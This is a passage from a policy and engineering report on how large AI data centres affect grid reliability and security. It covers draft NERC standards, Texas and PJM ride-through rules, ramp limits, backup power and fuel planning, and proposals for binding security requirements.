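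The split between owner and operator matters most where a developer leases its buildings to an AI company. The developer is clearly the owner, but the operator is whichever company "operates" the site. That could be the developer, whose engineers run the breakers, or the tenant, whose software controls when a gigawatt of computing starts and stops. The lease should settle which of them registers and give that company control over the equipment it is responsible for.

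### What the first standards would require

In August, NERC (2026) published three new standards for comment, along with revisions to two existing ones. Meier (2026), in *NERC Computational Load Update*, a presentation by an engineer at the Texas grid operator ERCOT, summarises the duties in those drafts:

| Draft standard | Main duties for data-centre companies |
|---|---|
| CLO-001 | Cooperate with connection studies. Supply modelling data, including settings for disconnection, ride-through and recovery, and update it at least every 13 months |
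| CLO-002 | Supply the data that control rooms ask for, follow their instructions, and keep a working line of communication with trained staff |
| CLO-003 | Record faults and breaker operations, and set up a process for choosing and changing protection settings |

These standards would improve information and communication, but they set no limit on how much demand a site may drop or how fast. NERC's drafters left out technical figures because the technology is still changing and regions differ. They also reused the wording of existing standards wherever they could, which helped them work quickly. NERC's standards committee authorised the project on 18 March, and the final ballot closed about seven months later.

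The August drafts contain no cyber or physical security duty. Brinckman's list of the existing standards that supplied their wording covers connection, modelling, operations, communications and protection, but includes no CIP standard. A company's lawyers should check the text that NERC filed in November, but a late addition of security duties is unlikely because NERC had already sent its proposal for a computational-load security standard to a different working group. Two of the drafted duties could still help security. A formal process for changing protection settings makes an unauthorised change easier to notice, and trained staff who take instructions by telephone can question a false one.

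Patel reports that NERC filed in November, ahead of FERC's deadline. Brinckman expected FERC to approve the standards in the first quarter of 2027, and Meier advised companies in Texas to prepare for implementation from 2027. NERC wrote separate implementation plans for CLO-001, CLO-002 and CLO-003, so their duties may begin on different dates.

The numerical limits are due in the second phase. A NERC working group has drafted a request for a standard on how computational loads behave during disturbances. The standard would cover ride-through, how quickly demand must recover, and how much current a site may draw while voltage is low. Meier describes two further proposals, one requiring sites to report unexpected disconnections and find the cause, and the other requiring planners to study the loss and return of whole clusters of data centres.

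It is uncertain whether the second phase will include security. The working group that received the proposal has not committed NERC to a standard, and NERC's security review recommended only continued monitoring of large loads. FERC has also said it doesn't expect the March work plan to forecast everything. Anyone who wants a security standard for grid-facing systems should therefore try to get it into the plan before 1 March 2027.

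### Staying connected through a disturbance

Ride-through is the most developed of the limits, because grid operators have already seen what happens without it. ESIG, an association of grid engineers, explains that data-centre designers normally follow an industry curve meant to protect the computers. Under this curve, a power supply has to survive a complete loss of voltage for only about 20 milliseconds. ERCOT's *NOGRR Comments* (2026) report that, as a result, sites in many cases lost all or nearly all of their demand when a distant fault pushed their voltage just below 70% or 80% of normal for a little over 20 milliseconds. Even a fault that relays and breakers clear correctly usually lasts longer than that.

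The data centre's UPS batteries hold much more energy than ride-through needs. If voltage at a 100 MW building falls to 60% of normal for half a second, the building can cut its grid draw in proportion, to 60 MW, while the batteries supply the other 40 MW. That takes 5.6 kilowatt-hours, less than a tenth of what an electric car's battery holds. The difficulty is in the electronics and settings, because many UPS units were built to disconnect from the grid completely when voltage drops.

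Texas has the first binding rule of this kind for data centres on a whole regional grid. The state's utility commission approved the rule, numbered NOGRR282 in ERCOT's rulebook, on 9 July 2026, and it took effect on 1 August. Henry reports that a draft NERC white paper recommends it as the baseline for a national standard.

ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) and PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026) share most of their figures. Under both, a site must stay connected indefinitely while voltage is between 90% and 110% of normal, for two seconds at 80% to 90%, and for a quarter of a second at 35% to 50%. Once voltage is back above 90%, the site has two seconds to restore at least 90% of its earlier demand. During the dip, it may draw up to 150% of its normal maximum current for no more than half a second. The table gives the main differences.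 Its PJM entries come from the September draft, except for the dates, which come from PJM's November announcement.

| | Texas | PJM |
|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 August 2026 | Awaiting FERC's approval; proposed start on 16 January 2027 |
| Size of site | 75 MW, ERCOT's threshold for large loads | 50 MW, connected at 100 kV or above |
| Existing sites | Exempt if operating or far enough advanced by 14 November 2025, unless they later make a major change | Must comply within a year of the rule's start or of opening, whichever is later |
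| Demand while voltage is at 50% to 80% | May fall further than the voltage if the equipment requires it; tighter for sites that complete their agreements after 1 January 2028 | May fall only in proportion to the voltage |
| Voltage below 35% | Stay connected for 0.15 seconds | Stay connected for 0.25 seconds |
| Frequency the site must tolerate for about five minutes | 57.5 to 63.0 Hz | 57.0 to 61.8 Hz |
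| Sites that threaten the grid | ERCOT may order them to disconnect after a failure | PJM may demand compliance within 90 days |

PJM's treatment of existing sites is the most important difference. Data centres that were already running caused the loss in July, and a rule for new sites alone would not have prevented them from causing another. But a year is a short time to bring them into compliance. If PJM's 10 GW of computational loads consisted entirely of 100 MW buildings, engineers would have to finish about two buildings a week. Some will need only new settings, but others will need new equipment, and PJM said in September that it was considering extensions. Existing sites need not comply until January 2028, so even if they all meet the deadline, the region faces another summer with much the same risk.

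Both rules also restrict the counters that switch a site to backup power after a set number of dips. A site may not use a counter where it must ride through each dip. If its equipment can't work without one, the site must tolerate at least six dips in 90 seconds. That would have been just enough in Virginia in 2024, when six short faults occurred in 82 seconds.

Texas improves on PJM's September draft in one respect, by requiring protection equipment to stay connected beyond the minimum times for as long as the equipment safely can. Without this requirement, every site could set its UPS to disconnect as soon as the rule allows. If a breaker then failed and a deep voltage dip lasted 0.3 seconds instead of 0.1, all the sites would disconnect from the grid together. PJM's draft does let transmission owners set stricter requirements, so a utility could add this one.

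Large customers resisted the Texas rule. An association of industrial electricity users argued that ERCOT had no authority over retail customers and should offer "guidance" instead of requirements. Others doubted that suitable equipment was available. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, first asked ERCOT to move the cut-off for exemptions from November 2025 to January 2027, then proposed June 2026 instead. ERCOT kept the November 2025 date but applied the strictest limit on cutting demand during a dip only to sites that complete their agreements after 1 January 2028.

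Cooper (2026) argues in *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability* that firm rules needn't slow construction, because the first sites built to the Texas standard are about to start operating. Cooper runs ON.energy, a battery company that stands to gain from such rules. The new sites show that developers will build to the standard, but nobody will know whether the equipment works until a real fault occurs.

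Utility Dive reports that a site in Texas that fails to ride through a grid disturbance doesn't face an immediate penalty. After ERCOT asks, the site has 90 days to find the cause, another 90 to write a plan and 180 more to carry it out, almost a year in total. ERCOT can order the site off the grid in the meantime if it poses an imminent risk. The order should allow time to reduce demand gradually, because a sudden drop could cause the disturbance that ERCOT wants to avoid.

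### Choosing how much demand may disappear at once

A simple calculation shows how planners could set a limit. Suppose a grid has 100 GW of generators running, their inertia constant *H* is 4 seconds, and 3 GW of demand disappears. The formula used earlier for the 1 GW campus gives the initial rise in frequency:

60 × 3 ÷ (2 × 4 × 100) = 0.225, or about 0.23 Hz per second

This assumes that all 3 GW disappears at once, that the grid has no connection to its neighbours, and that turbine controls and other customers' equipment haven't yet reacted. If nothing reacted, frequency would take a little over two seconds to pass 60.5 Hz, the level at which some generators may start to disconnect. In practice, turbine controls would begin to slow the rise before then.

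The calculation also helps to explain the two-second recovery time in both rules. In the example, frequency could rise by at most 0.45 Hz before the demand returned. ERCOT's *NOGRR Comments* (27 March 2026) similarly warn that one large site, or several close together, could drop more demand than the Texas grid can lose and remain stable.

PJM had almost exactly this much demand on 22 July, when its load fell from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW, according to Utility Dive. Frequency rose by only 0.092 Hz because the rest of the eastern network shared the disturbance. The example applies better to Texas, whose grid has only small links to its neighbours.

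Planners can also run the calculation backwards. If they decide that frequency must not rise faster than 0.1 Hz per second, the largest acceptable loss is:

0.1 × 2 × 4 × 100 ÷ 60 = 1.33 GW

On a mild night with 60 GW of generators running and an inertia constant of 3 seconds, the same target allows a sudden loss of only 600 MW of demand. The limit has to hold in the worst hour, so the example campus would be too large for this grid to lose all at once. Its owner could divide the ten buildings into two separately controlled groups of 500 MW each.

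The 0.1 Hz target is an illustration, and keeping local voltage safe may require a lower limit. The limit should apply to all the demand that a single cause could disconnect, including separate campuses that take the same remote updates. Ride-through rules don't remove the problem entirely. If one fault disturbed 10 GW of data centres and each restored only the required 90% of its demand, the grid would still lose 1 GW of demand.

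### Ramp limits and batteries

A ramp limit caps how many megawatts a site's demand may rise or fall per minute, whatever the cause. It applies even if an intruder stops every job while voltage and frequency are normal. Ride-through rules don't cover that case because they only govern how a site reacts to grid disturbances.

PJM's rules do not yet limit data centres' ramp rates. In its June order, FERC criticised the rules for specifying neither ramp rates nor ride-through, but PJM's November proposal covered only ride-through. *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026) schedules the work on ramp rates for the first quarter of 2027. Ramp limits matter more for security than ride-through requirements because they address changes in demand that begin inside the site.

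The cheapest way to meet a ramp limit is with software. The scheduler can stop jobs in batches, or give idle chips dummy work and gradually reduce it. Either method wastes some computing or electricity and protects only against accidents. A battery with independent controls costs more but also works during an intrusion.

If demand inside the site drops suddenly by *D* megawatts and the limit is *R* megawatts per minute, the battery must absorb:

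Energy in megawatt-hours = *D*² ÷ (2 × *R* × 60)

With a limit of 50 MW per minute, a battery needs 15 MWh of capacity to cover a sudden 300 MW drop in demand, which a large site might cause at the end of a training phase. Losing the whole 1,000 MW load would require 167 MWh, because the energy grows with the square of the drop. The battery must also be able to charge at a rate equal to the full drop, 300 MW or 1,000 MW. It is therefore more practical to size the battery for the 300 MW drop and divide the controls so that nobody can shut down the whole campus with one command.

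UPS batteries can't easily smooth changes in demand, because their owners keep them full in case the power fails, and a full battery can't absorb energy when demand falls. A smoothing battery has to stay about half charged so that it can handle both rises and falls. If the same battery provides both smoothing and backup power, its controller must reserve enough energy to keep the servers running until the generators start.

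Smoothing rapid swings in demand takes little stored energy but wears out a battery. If demand switches every five seconds between 150 MW above its average and 150 MW below it, the battery stores only about 0.2 megawatt-hours in each cycle but goes through 8,640 cycles a day. Capacitors and flywheels tolerate frequent cycling better, so a site might use them for the rapid swings and keep the battery for larger changes.

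A ramp limit also needs an exception for emergencies. When the grid is short of power, operators may need customers to cut demand within seconds, and PJM's draft exempts sites from its frequency rule while they do so. If a network message could trigger the exception, an intruder could forge the message and escape the limit. It is safer to trigger the exception with an on-site relay that detects low frequency directly, because an intruder can't easily fake the frequency of the whole grid.

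### Returning from backup power

A site that stays connected through a dip must restore its demand within two seconds. The grid's generators are then still producing nearly as much as before the fault, so the quick return of demand restores the balance. A site that has switched to its own generators should come back slowly, because ten minutes after the fault grid operators may have cut generation, and a sudden return could cause the shortage that NERC warns of.

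The campus could return one building to grid power every three minutes, taking 27 minutes from first to last and adding about 37 MW a minute. PJM and the utility should be able to pause the sequence at any point. In July, about 3,800 MW returned within 30 minutes, an average of at least 127 MW a minute across all the sites. Separate schedules for each site therefore aren't enough if dozens of neighbouring sites start returning together, so the control room needs to decide the order in which they return.

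Timers and mechanical interlocks can enforce the three-minute gap even if someone tampers with the site's software. Staff should start the sequence only after calling the control room on a number they already hold, rather than trusting an incoming call. The generators also need enough fuel to keep the last building running until it reconnects, in case the operators pause the return for several hours.

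### Testing the limits and recording what happens

NERC's alert recommends testing a site at full load and no load, with its computing equipment running. Where possible, engineers should also raise and lower the voltage by 10%, for example by adjusting a transformer. They should check relays, breakers and communications, and warn the operators of nearby power plants beforehand. On a gigawatt campus, testing one building at a time would be sensible, so that a mistake changes demand by 100 MW rather than a gigawatt.

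A 10% voltage change only reaches the edge of the range in which the site must run indefinitely, so a building could pass that test and still disconnect when voltage falls to 50%. Few utilities would cause a dip that deep on purpose. The owner should therefore test a sample of UPS units in a laboratory, including six dips within 90 seconds, and then confirm that every installed unit has the same firmware and settings as those tested.

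The alert's tests don't check whether the limits would hold during an intrusion. The owner can test this by disconnecting the smoothing battery's controller from the network, having the scheduler stop a building's jobs, and checking that demand on the grid still falls no faster than permitted. The owner can also order the breakers to reconnect two buildings at once, which the timers should block.

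Recorders show whether the site responds to a real fault as its owner promised. The August draft of CLO-003 calls for three kinds: one logs when each breaker opens or closes, one captures detailed voltage and current waveforms during a fault, and one tracks slower swings over a longer period. Their clocks must be synchronised, and the company responsible must restore any recorder that fails.

The order of events in these records helps show the cause. If voltage dips first and demand falls a few hundredths of a second later, the site was probably reacting to a fault. If demand falls while voltage is steady, the change began inside the site, and investigators should search the computer logs for the command that caused it. They need to do this quickly, because someone may have stopped one building's servers as a trial before stopping all ten.

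## Keeping essential systems running when grid power fails

Limits on sudden changes in demand protect the grid, but they can't keep the campus running for long if an attack or accident disables the utility's substation. The owner has to decide beforehand which equipment will get backup power, for how long and from what source. Most of an AI training site can stop without lasting harm, so backing up only the rest saves a lot of money.

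### Deciding what must keep running

For each system, the owner should estimate how long it could go without power before someone gets hurt, equipment breaks, data disappears or customers lose a service that no other site can provide. These are reasonable starting points for the example campus:

| System | Effect of losing power | Longest acceptable gap | Suitable backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | The run stops and loses any unsaved work | Days, after a clean save | Batteries that last long enough to save |
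| Cooling for running servers | Chips overheat and shut down | Seconds to minutes | Batteries for pumps, generators for the rest |
| Storage and internal network | Half-written data may be corrupted | None until a clean shutdown | Batteries and generators |
| Customer services | Ranges from annoyance to danger | Seconds for the most important | Generators, or spare capacity elsewhere |
| Fire alarms, locks and cameras | Staff can't detect fires or intruders | None | Their own batteries, then generators |
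| Systems that guard model weights | Thieves may face fewer obstacles | None while the weights are in use | The same |
| Relays, site controls and telephones | Staff can't reconnect the site safely | None | The same |

If software saves a training run every hour, a sudden power failure wastes half an hour of work on average. With a few minutes of battery power, the software can make a final save and lose almost nothing. Song and colleagues cite research showing that operators would pay less than a tenth as much for electricity to run interruptible work, such as early training, as for electricity to run on-demand services with guaranteed performance.

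Cooling is essential only for servers that are still running. The others need it for just a few minutes after they shut down, to remove the remaining heat. Losing cooling can have serious consequences. In late 2025, a mistake during cooling maintenance at a CyrusOne data centre disrupted global financial trading for 11 hours, according to *Annual outage analysis 2026*, a report from the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026).

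Systems that guard model weights use little power, but an intruder could cut the supply to disable cameras or to enter with repair crews. If all backup fails, doors should still let people out but not in. Servers should require authorised staff to unlock the weights before loading them again, because the weights are safer encrypted on a server that is off than in use while the cameras are down.

The power needed for essential systems has to include more than computers. In the breakdown Song and colleagues use for multi-tenant data centres, computing equipment takes 56% of the power, cooling 22%, and conversion losses and other uses 22%. At those shares, 100 MW would support only 56 MW of computing equipment. Newer AI sites may need less for cooling, so the owner should measure the share.

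### The energy and fuel required

Running the whole 1,000-megawatt campus on batteries for five minutes takes about 83 megawatt-hours (1,000 × 5 ÷ 60). A diesel generator burns roughly 0.27 litres of fuel per kilowatt-hour, and the table is based on road tankers that carry 34,000 litres each.

| | Whole campus (1,000 MW) | Essential systems (100 MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Five minutes on batteries | 83 MWh | 8.3 MWh |
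| 24 hours on diesel | 24,000 MWh | 2,400 MWh |
| Fuel for 24 hours | 6.5 million litres | 650,000 litres |
| Tanker loads per day | About 190 | 19 |
| Fuel for 14 days | 91 million litres | 9.1 million litres |
| Fuel for 60 days | 389 million litres | 39 million litres |

Once the tanks were empty, the whole campus would need a tanker every seven and a half minutes, or 192 a day. Nineteen deliveries a day would be demanding but possible.

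Stopping the training servers also makes the batteries last longer. Each 100 MW building has 8.3 megawatt-hours of battery storage. If the servers spend one minute at full power saving their work and the building then drops to 10 MW, the remaining energy lasts 40 minutes, enough time for a technician to start a generator by hand if it failed to start automatically. This works only if the wiring lets essential equipment draw on all the building's batteries.

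Whether to back up the other 900 MW depends on what the servers do. At an assumed $1,000 per kilowatt, the extra generators would cost $900 million, or $45 million a year over 20 years. The attack assumed earlier, which stops the campus for 60 days once in 200 years, would average 0.3 days of downtime a year. If idle servers waste $16 million a day, the generators would prevent losses of only about $4 million a year.

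The answer changes if the data centre serves paying customers. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) estimates that such work can earn $100 billion a year per gigawatt. At that rate, the same attack would cost an average of about $74 million a year in lost sales from the 900 MW. The estimate assumes current prices and full use, and a company that could move its customers to another site would lose less. Even so, it shows why a single backup requirement would not suit all AI sites.

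### How backup fails and which tests reveal it

Many data centres go down in a grid failure even though they have generators. In a 2025 Uptime Institute survey, power problems caused 45% of operators' most recent serious outages. For the institute's 2026 survey, Donnellan and colleagues asked 129 respondents for the most common causes of their power-related outages, and 39% named UPS failures, 34% transfer switches and 28% generators. Respondents could choose up to three causes, and the survey didn't record how often each device worked, so these percentages are not failure rates.

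Failure rates for generators come from Marqusee and Stringer (2023), in *Distributed Energy Resource (DER) Reliability for Backup Electric Power Systems*, a report from the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL). They calculate the chance that a generator is still running *t* hours into an outage as:

*A* × (1 − *F*) × e^(−*t*/*M*)

*A* is the chance that a generator is fit for service when an outage begins, *F* is the chance that it fails to start, and *M* is the average number of hours it runs before failing. For a well-maintained diesel generator, *A* is 99.5%, *F* is about 1% and *M* is about 1,100 hours. Poor maintenance can raise *F* to 2% and cut *M* to 50 hours.

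| Diesel generator | Still running after 24 hours | Still running after 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| Well maintained | 96% | 73% |
| Poorly maintained, with the same *A* | 60% | 0.1% |

The formula leaves out repairs. Marqusee and Stringer advise planners to assume that a failed generator may stay out of service until the grid returns, because parts and technicians may not arrive during a long outage.

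The essential systems need 40 generators of 2.5 MW. If the owner installs 44 and maintains them well, there is a 98% chance that at least 40 will still be running after a day. For the same chance over two weeks, the owner would need about 65. With poor maintenance, only about 27 of the 44 would last a day, enough for 66 MW. These figures assume that generators fail independently. Contaminated fuel or a bad software update could stop all of them, so the owner should divide the fuel between separate tanks and update only a few generator controllers at a time.

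Maintenance staff often start a generator for a few minutes without any load, which shows little except that the engine turns. Better tests look like this:

| Possible failure | Test that reveals it |
|---|---|
| Old UPS batteries run down early | Discharge them at full load and time them |
| A transfer switch sticks | Open one building's grid breaker |
| A generator fails to start | Start it from cold, without warning the staff |
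| A generator overheats after some hours | Run it at full load for 24 hours |
| Water or dirt has spoiled the fuel | Analyse a sample from the bottom of the tank |
| Fuel doesn't arrive | Order a delivery on a holiday night |
| Cooling restarts too slowly | Measure chip temperatures during a real transfer |
| Controls depend on an outside login service | Disconnect the internet during the test |
| Only one engineer knows the procedure | Let the night shift carry it out |

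The last test deserves as much attention as the equipment. Of the respondents who reported outages partly caused by human error, 59% blamed staff who didn't follow procedures. In the 2025 survey, 87% of those who had suffered a serious outage thought better management, processes or configuration would have prevented it.

Engineers should test generators one building at a time to avoid disturbing the grid. The electrical manufacturers' association NEMA notes that the Environmental Protection Agency does not limit how long a generator can run in an emergency and allows 100 hours a year for other purposes. Eleven monthly one-hour tests and one 24-hour test take 35 hours, which is within that limit, though local air permits may be stricter.

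A reviewer should read the generator test log closely. Forty-four generators tested monthly make 528 starts a year. At a 1% failure rate, about five of those starts would fail on average, and the chance of none failing is 0.5%. A year with no recorded failures may be the result of excellent maintenance, but it may also mean that staff don't write failures down.

### Comparing the sources of backup power

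The table compares ways to supply the 100 MW of essential systems, though the second grid route serves the whole campus. The gas plant's cost is scaled down from Holbrook and colleagues' estimate of about $5 billion per gigawatt of computing. The other costs are assumptions.

| Source | Rough cost | How long it lasts | Dependence on fuel | Exposure to the same attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second grid route | $125 million | As long as the grid does | None on site | Fails in a regional blackout or an attack on both routes |
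| Diesel generators | $100 million, before spares | One to three days, then as deliveries allow | Tankers | Survives the loss of the substation; roadblocks or shortages could stop it |
| Gas turbines or engines | $500 million | Weeks or months | A continuous pipeline supply | Survives the loss of the substation; damage to the pipeline stops it |
| Large battery | $100 million for four hours | Hours | None | Survives unless it is nearby or shares compromised controls |
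| Co-located power plant | Depends on the contract | Months, if the plant keeps running | Gas, or reactor fuel that lasts well over a year | Often shares a switchyard with the grid |

Batteries suit short gaps in power. At an assumed $250 per kilowatt-hour, a battery able to run the essential systems for 24 hours would cost $600 million, six times as much as the generators. 451 Research, an analyst firm, describes a more practical design in which a battery can run a whole site for about four hours or quickly take over part of the load, such as the cooling.

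Large gas turbines run longer between failures than diesel generators. By Marqusee and Stringer's figures, about 87% of them would still be running after two weeks, compared with 73% of diesels, provided fuel keeps flowing. An older NREL study also found gas generators slightly less likely to fail in an outage, but its assumptions about fuel security would not hold if someone deliberately damaged a pipeline.

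An adjacent power plant may not be available when the data centre needs it. Reactors usually shut down when they lose their grid connection. Holbrook and colleagues report that two Texas data centres paired with existing plants must cut their demand or switch to backup power within 30 minutes if the grid operator, ERCOT, needs the plants' output.

The example campus could sensibly combine batteries for the first minutes, diesel generators for the essential systems, and a second grid route for everything else. The generators and the second route fail for different reasons, so one attack is unlikely to stop both.

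### Why on-site generation is no full escape

Many developers now plan to run AI sites mainly on their own generation, usually because a grid connection would take too long. Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026) reports that developers had announced more than 115 GW of gas plants by October. Only 4.9 GW was operating and 15.8 GW was under construction, so most of the total may never be built.

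The completed plants are still large. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* reported 1.5 GW of turbines at xAI's two sites around Memphis. Vantage, a data-centre developer, has run a Virginia site entirely on eight gas turbines since September 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI was about to open a 1.4 GW off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, with more than 500 engines of 4.25 MW each. Together the engines can produce at least 2.1 GW, so the site can keep running even if many of them fail.

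Extra engines don't help if the gas supply fails. A gigawatt of engines needs about 200 million cubic feet of gas a day, according to Holbrook and colleagues. They recommend a contract for firm supply, because a pipeline company can cut off customers with interruptible contracts when gas is short. Depending on the site, they also suggest a second pipeline, engines that can burn another fuel, or stored liquefied gas. A day's supply of liquefied gas for a gigawatt would take about 9.4 million litres of tank space, so storage is much more practical for the essential systems alone. Some pipeline compressors run on grid electricity, so a regional blackout could also stop an off-grid campus by cutting off its gas.

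In July 2026, an off-grid data centre in Virginia lost its gas turbines for 24 hours and had to run on diesel backup, according to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026).

Holbrook and colleagues have seen projects plan for 99% or 99.9% availability when running alone, and for a tenth of that downtime once they connect to the grid. At 99%, a site would be without full power for almost 88 hours a year. Their examples include a 1,000 MW data centre with 1,200 MW of its own generation and permission to import only 250 MW. If its own generators failed, the site would have to stop most of its computing, but the grid connection could supply more than twice the power needed for 100 MW of essential systems.

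Local controls also matter more on a small grid. If one 100 MW building suddenly stopped drawing power from an isolated 1,200 MW plant with an inertia constant of 2 seconds, frequency would initially rise at 1.25 Hz per second. On the eastern grid, it would rise at less than 0.002 Hz per second. An intruder who controlled one building might therefore black out an off-grid campus but would have little effect on a grid-connected campus. Even ordinary AI workloads change power demand too quickly for turbines to follow easily. At xAI's first Memphis site, demand jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, and the company installed 150 MW of batteries to absorb the swings.

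A fully off-grid plant probably falls outside the CIP standards, and it has no interconnection agreement in which a utility could require security. The lack of requirements is reasonable for protecting the grid, because the site can't disturb a network it isn't connected to. But the company's customers, and anyone worried about stolen model weights, have to rely on the owner's precautions. A site that never imports power but sells its surplus to the grid is different, because its generators affect the grid's frequency.

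### Who gets power back first

After a regional blackout, operators rebuild the grid from small islands around power plants that can start without outside help. They supply power early on to other power plants, reactor safety systems and control rooms. NERC considers large loads unlikely to get power back in the first stages unless the grid depends on them, as it does on gas compressor stations.

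Reconnecting a data centre too soon could collapse an island, a part of the grid running separately from the rest. With 1 GW of generators running and an inertia constant of 4 seconds, adding one 100 MW building would make the island's frequency fall by 0.75 Hz per second, while adding 10 MW would make it fall a tenth as fast. NERC recommends that grid operators and large sites set up communication in advance and restore the load in stages. The campus should put its essential systems on separate circuits that staff can reconnect 10 MW at a time.

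Hospitals and water supplies have a stronger claim to limited grid power than most AI services. If emergency services depend on the campus's computers, the company should tell the utility before a blackout and explain why no other site can do the work. It shouldn't expect priority for the campus's whole gigawatt load because a few of its customers are critical.

If only the campus's substation fails, the rest of the grid still works but the campus cannot connect to it. The utility may be able to build a temporary connection with part of the normal capacity. If that connection carries 300 MW and the essential systems need 100 MW, the owner could supply those first, use the other 200 MW for customer services, and leave training until last. Managers should agree on the order in writing beforehand, because every department will consider its own work urgent.

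### A repair that lasts weeks

Diesel generators are a poor way to power essential systems through a 60-day repair. Those systems alone would need 39 million litres of fuel, and only about 27% of well-maintained generators would run that long without needing repair. Fuel depots may also lose power or give priority to hospitals. Only 65% of the operators who answered the Uptime Institute's question on risk assessments said their assessments covered fuel supplies.

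The government may also want the generators to run before the owner needs them. The Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026) announced an order, in force from 24 to 27 January 2026, that let ERCOT direct data centres and other large customers to use their backup generation as a last resort during a winter storm. Running for three days would use 1.9 million litres of fuel at the example campus, even if only the essential systems' generators ran. The owner should therefore agree with the grid operator on a minimum fuel reserve.

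The US Army, Navy and Air Force require one to two weeks of backup power, according to NREL's *Emergency Diesel Generator Backup Power Systems for Military Bases*. Two weeks is also a reasonable target for the essential systems of a commercial campus. The campus could store three days of fuel and contract for the rest with suppliers that use different depots. It also needs a plan for outages longer than two weeks, such as using a temporary grid connection, renting turbines or relying on another campus.

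Moving work to another campus is often the cheapest option, but only if that campus has spare servers. The company should store encrypted copies of its data and model weights there in advance, because a hurried transfer during an emergency would give a thief a good opportunity to steal them.

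## Making stronger security requirements binding

Most of the protections described so far are voluntary for data-centre companies. A government that wants every large site to adopt them can write them into agreements with grid companies, NERC standards, federal leases and contracts, or a new law. It can also ask companies to commit to them. The times in the table are estimates.

| Route | Speed | Coverage | Durability | Enforcement |
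|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions in interconnection or transmission agreements | Months after filing, if FERC accepts them | Mostly new sites, region by region | As long as the agreement lasts | The utility can refuse to switch on the power, or limit service later |
| New CIP standards for computational loads | Three to six years | Registered sites, old and new; 50 MW or more under NERC's proposal | High, because changing a standard takes years too | Audits and daily penalties |
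| Federal leases and contracts | Months | Sites on federal land or with federal customers | Signed terms last, but a new president can change the policy | Loss of the lease or contract |
| New statute | Unpredictable, plus time to write rules | Whatever Congress chooses | Highest | Whatever Congress chooses |
| Voluntary commitments | Weeks | Companies that sign | Low | Mainly bad publicity |

PJM filed its ride-through rule in November 2026 and wants it to take effect in mid-January 2027. A security condition in an agreement could take effect as quickly after filing, though preparing the filing takes longer and FERC may reject it.

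NERC's first standards for computational loads took about eight months from authorisation to filing. If NERC began a security standard in March 2027 and filed it as quickly, FERC took six months to approve it, and companies had two years to comply, the requirements would take effect in about May 2030. At the pace of CIP-003-11, they would take effect in August 2033.

An agreement is easiest to enforce before the campus opens, when the utility can refuse to connect it. Disconnecting a working gigawatt site over a missed security test would be so drastic that the utility might never do it. The agreement should therefore include milder remedies, such as limiting the campus to 500 MW until the company fixes the problem.

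Regulators can sometimes turn a promise into an obligation. In March 2026, data-centre developers pledged to protect households from higher electricity prices. Three and a half months later, FERC proposed agreements that would secure minimum payments towards the grid upgrades built for large customers. In a statement attached to FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), Commissioner David Rosner wrote that the agreements would help ensure that companies kept their word. A public pledge on security could give regulators a similar starting point.

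### The Energy Secretary's proposal

The main chance to add security requirements to agreements came from a proposal about connection delays, which Energy Secretary Chris Wright sent to FERC on 23 October 2025. It was an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, an early outline of a possible rule. A 1977 law lets the Secretary propose rules that FERC must consider. Wright asked for final action by 30 April 2026.

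Most of the outline's fourteen principles concerned studies, deposits, upgrade costs and sites that share a connection with a power plant. Principle 7 offered faster connection to customers willing to cut their demand when the grid is short of capacity. Principle 14 suggested only that NERC review whether it needed new standards or categories of registered entity.

In comments to FERC that November, the Institute for Progress (IFP, 2025) supported the outline but argued that principle 14 did not go far enough. It wanted mandatory grid-safety and cybersecurity requirements for large computational loads.

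FERC missed Wright's deadline. On 16 April 2026 it issued a three-page order promising to act by the end of June (Holland & Knight, *FERC to Act on Large Load Interconnection Docket in June*, 2026). FERC promised "quick, efficient, and legally durable" reform but did not say whether it would write a rule. IFP published a fuller proposal before the June decision.

### Faster connection in exchange for security

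IFP proposes both interim security controls and permanent standards. A data centre could use the faster route in principle 7 only if it accepted the interim controls in its interconnection agreement. FERC would also order NERC to write permanent CIP standards for computational loads by 31 December 2026. Data centres that took the ordinary route would have no new security duties until those standards were in place.

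The interim conditions contain nine controls, which IFP presents as a minimum. The right-hand column shows one way to apply them to the example campus.

| Control | On the example campus |
|---|---|
| List the operational technology that affects the grid, and its communication links | Include the scheduler, relays, UPS and generator controllers, cooling controls and every vendor connection |
| Separate office, AI computing and control networks | Let the scheduler send only a few kinds of command to power equipment |
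| Authenticate and encrypt operating messages where the equipment allows it | Protect the links to the utility and PJM first |
| Require a second login factor, keep logs, and restrict remote and vendor access | Open the UPS maker's connection only for a booked job |
| Find and patch flaws in operational systems | Update one building, wait, then update the others |
| Control changes to protection settings, load-management logic, backup generation and the use of the computers | Have two people approve each change, and tell the utility before a cloud-service building switches to AI training |
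| Promptly report cyber incidents that could affect demand | Telephone the utility and PJM if an intruder reaches the scheduler, even if demand is still steady |
| Physically protect the customer's substation, relay panels, telecommunications and backup-power controls | Protect the 230 kV to 34.5 kV substation and the control rooms for the 400 generators |
| Obtain an outside assessor's attestation before the site receives power, and again periodically | Keep each building's grid breaker open until the assessor signs |

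The last control would need careful timing. If the company opens one building a month, the assessor could start before the first opens by examining the systems that all ten will share: the customer's substation, the scheduler and the link to PJM. Each later building would need only a shorter check of its own UPS, generator and cooling controls. The assessor can't test those controls without electricity, so the agreement should allow a small temporary supply, perhaps 10 MW, for testing.

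IFP doesn't say how often the assessor should return. A yearly visit would be reasonable, with another after any major change, and the assessor should use the unannounced checks described earlier.

On the second track, IFP wants NERC to decide the technical details, including which data-centre systems matter to the grid, what controls each needs and when a company must report an incident. NERC would also have to reconcile the security duties with the rules on modelling, ride-through and operating instructions. For example, if a utility orders a change in UPS settings to improve ride-through, the change-control rule should not delay it for months.

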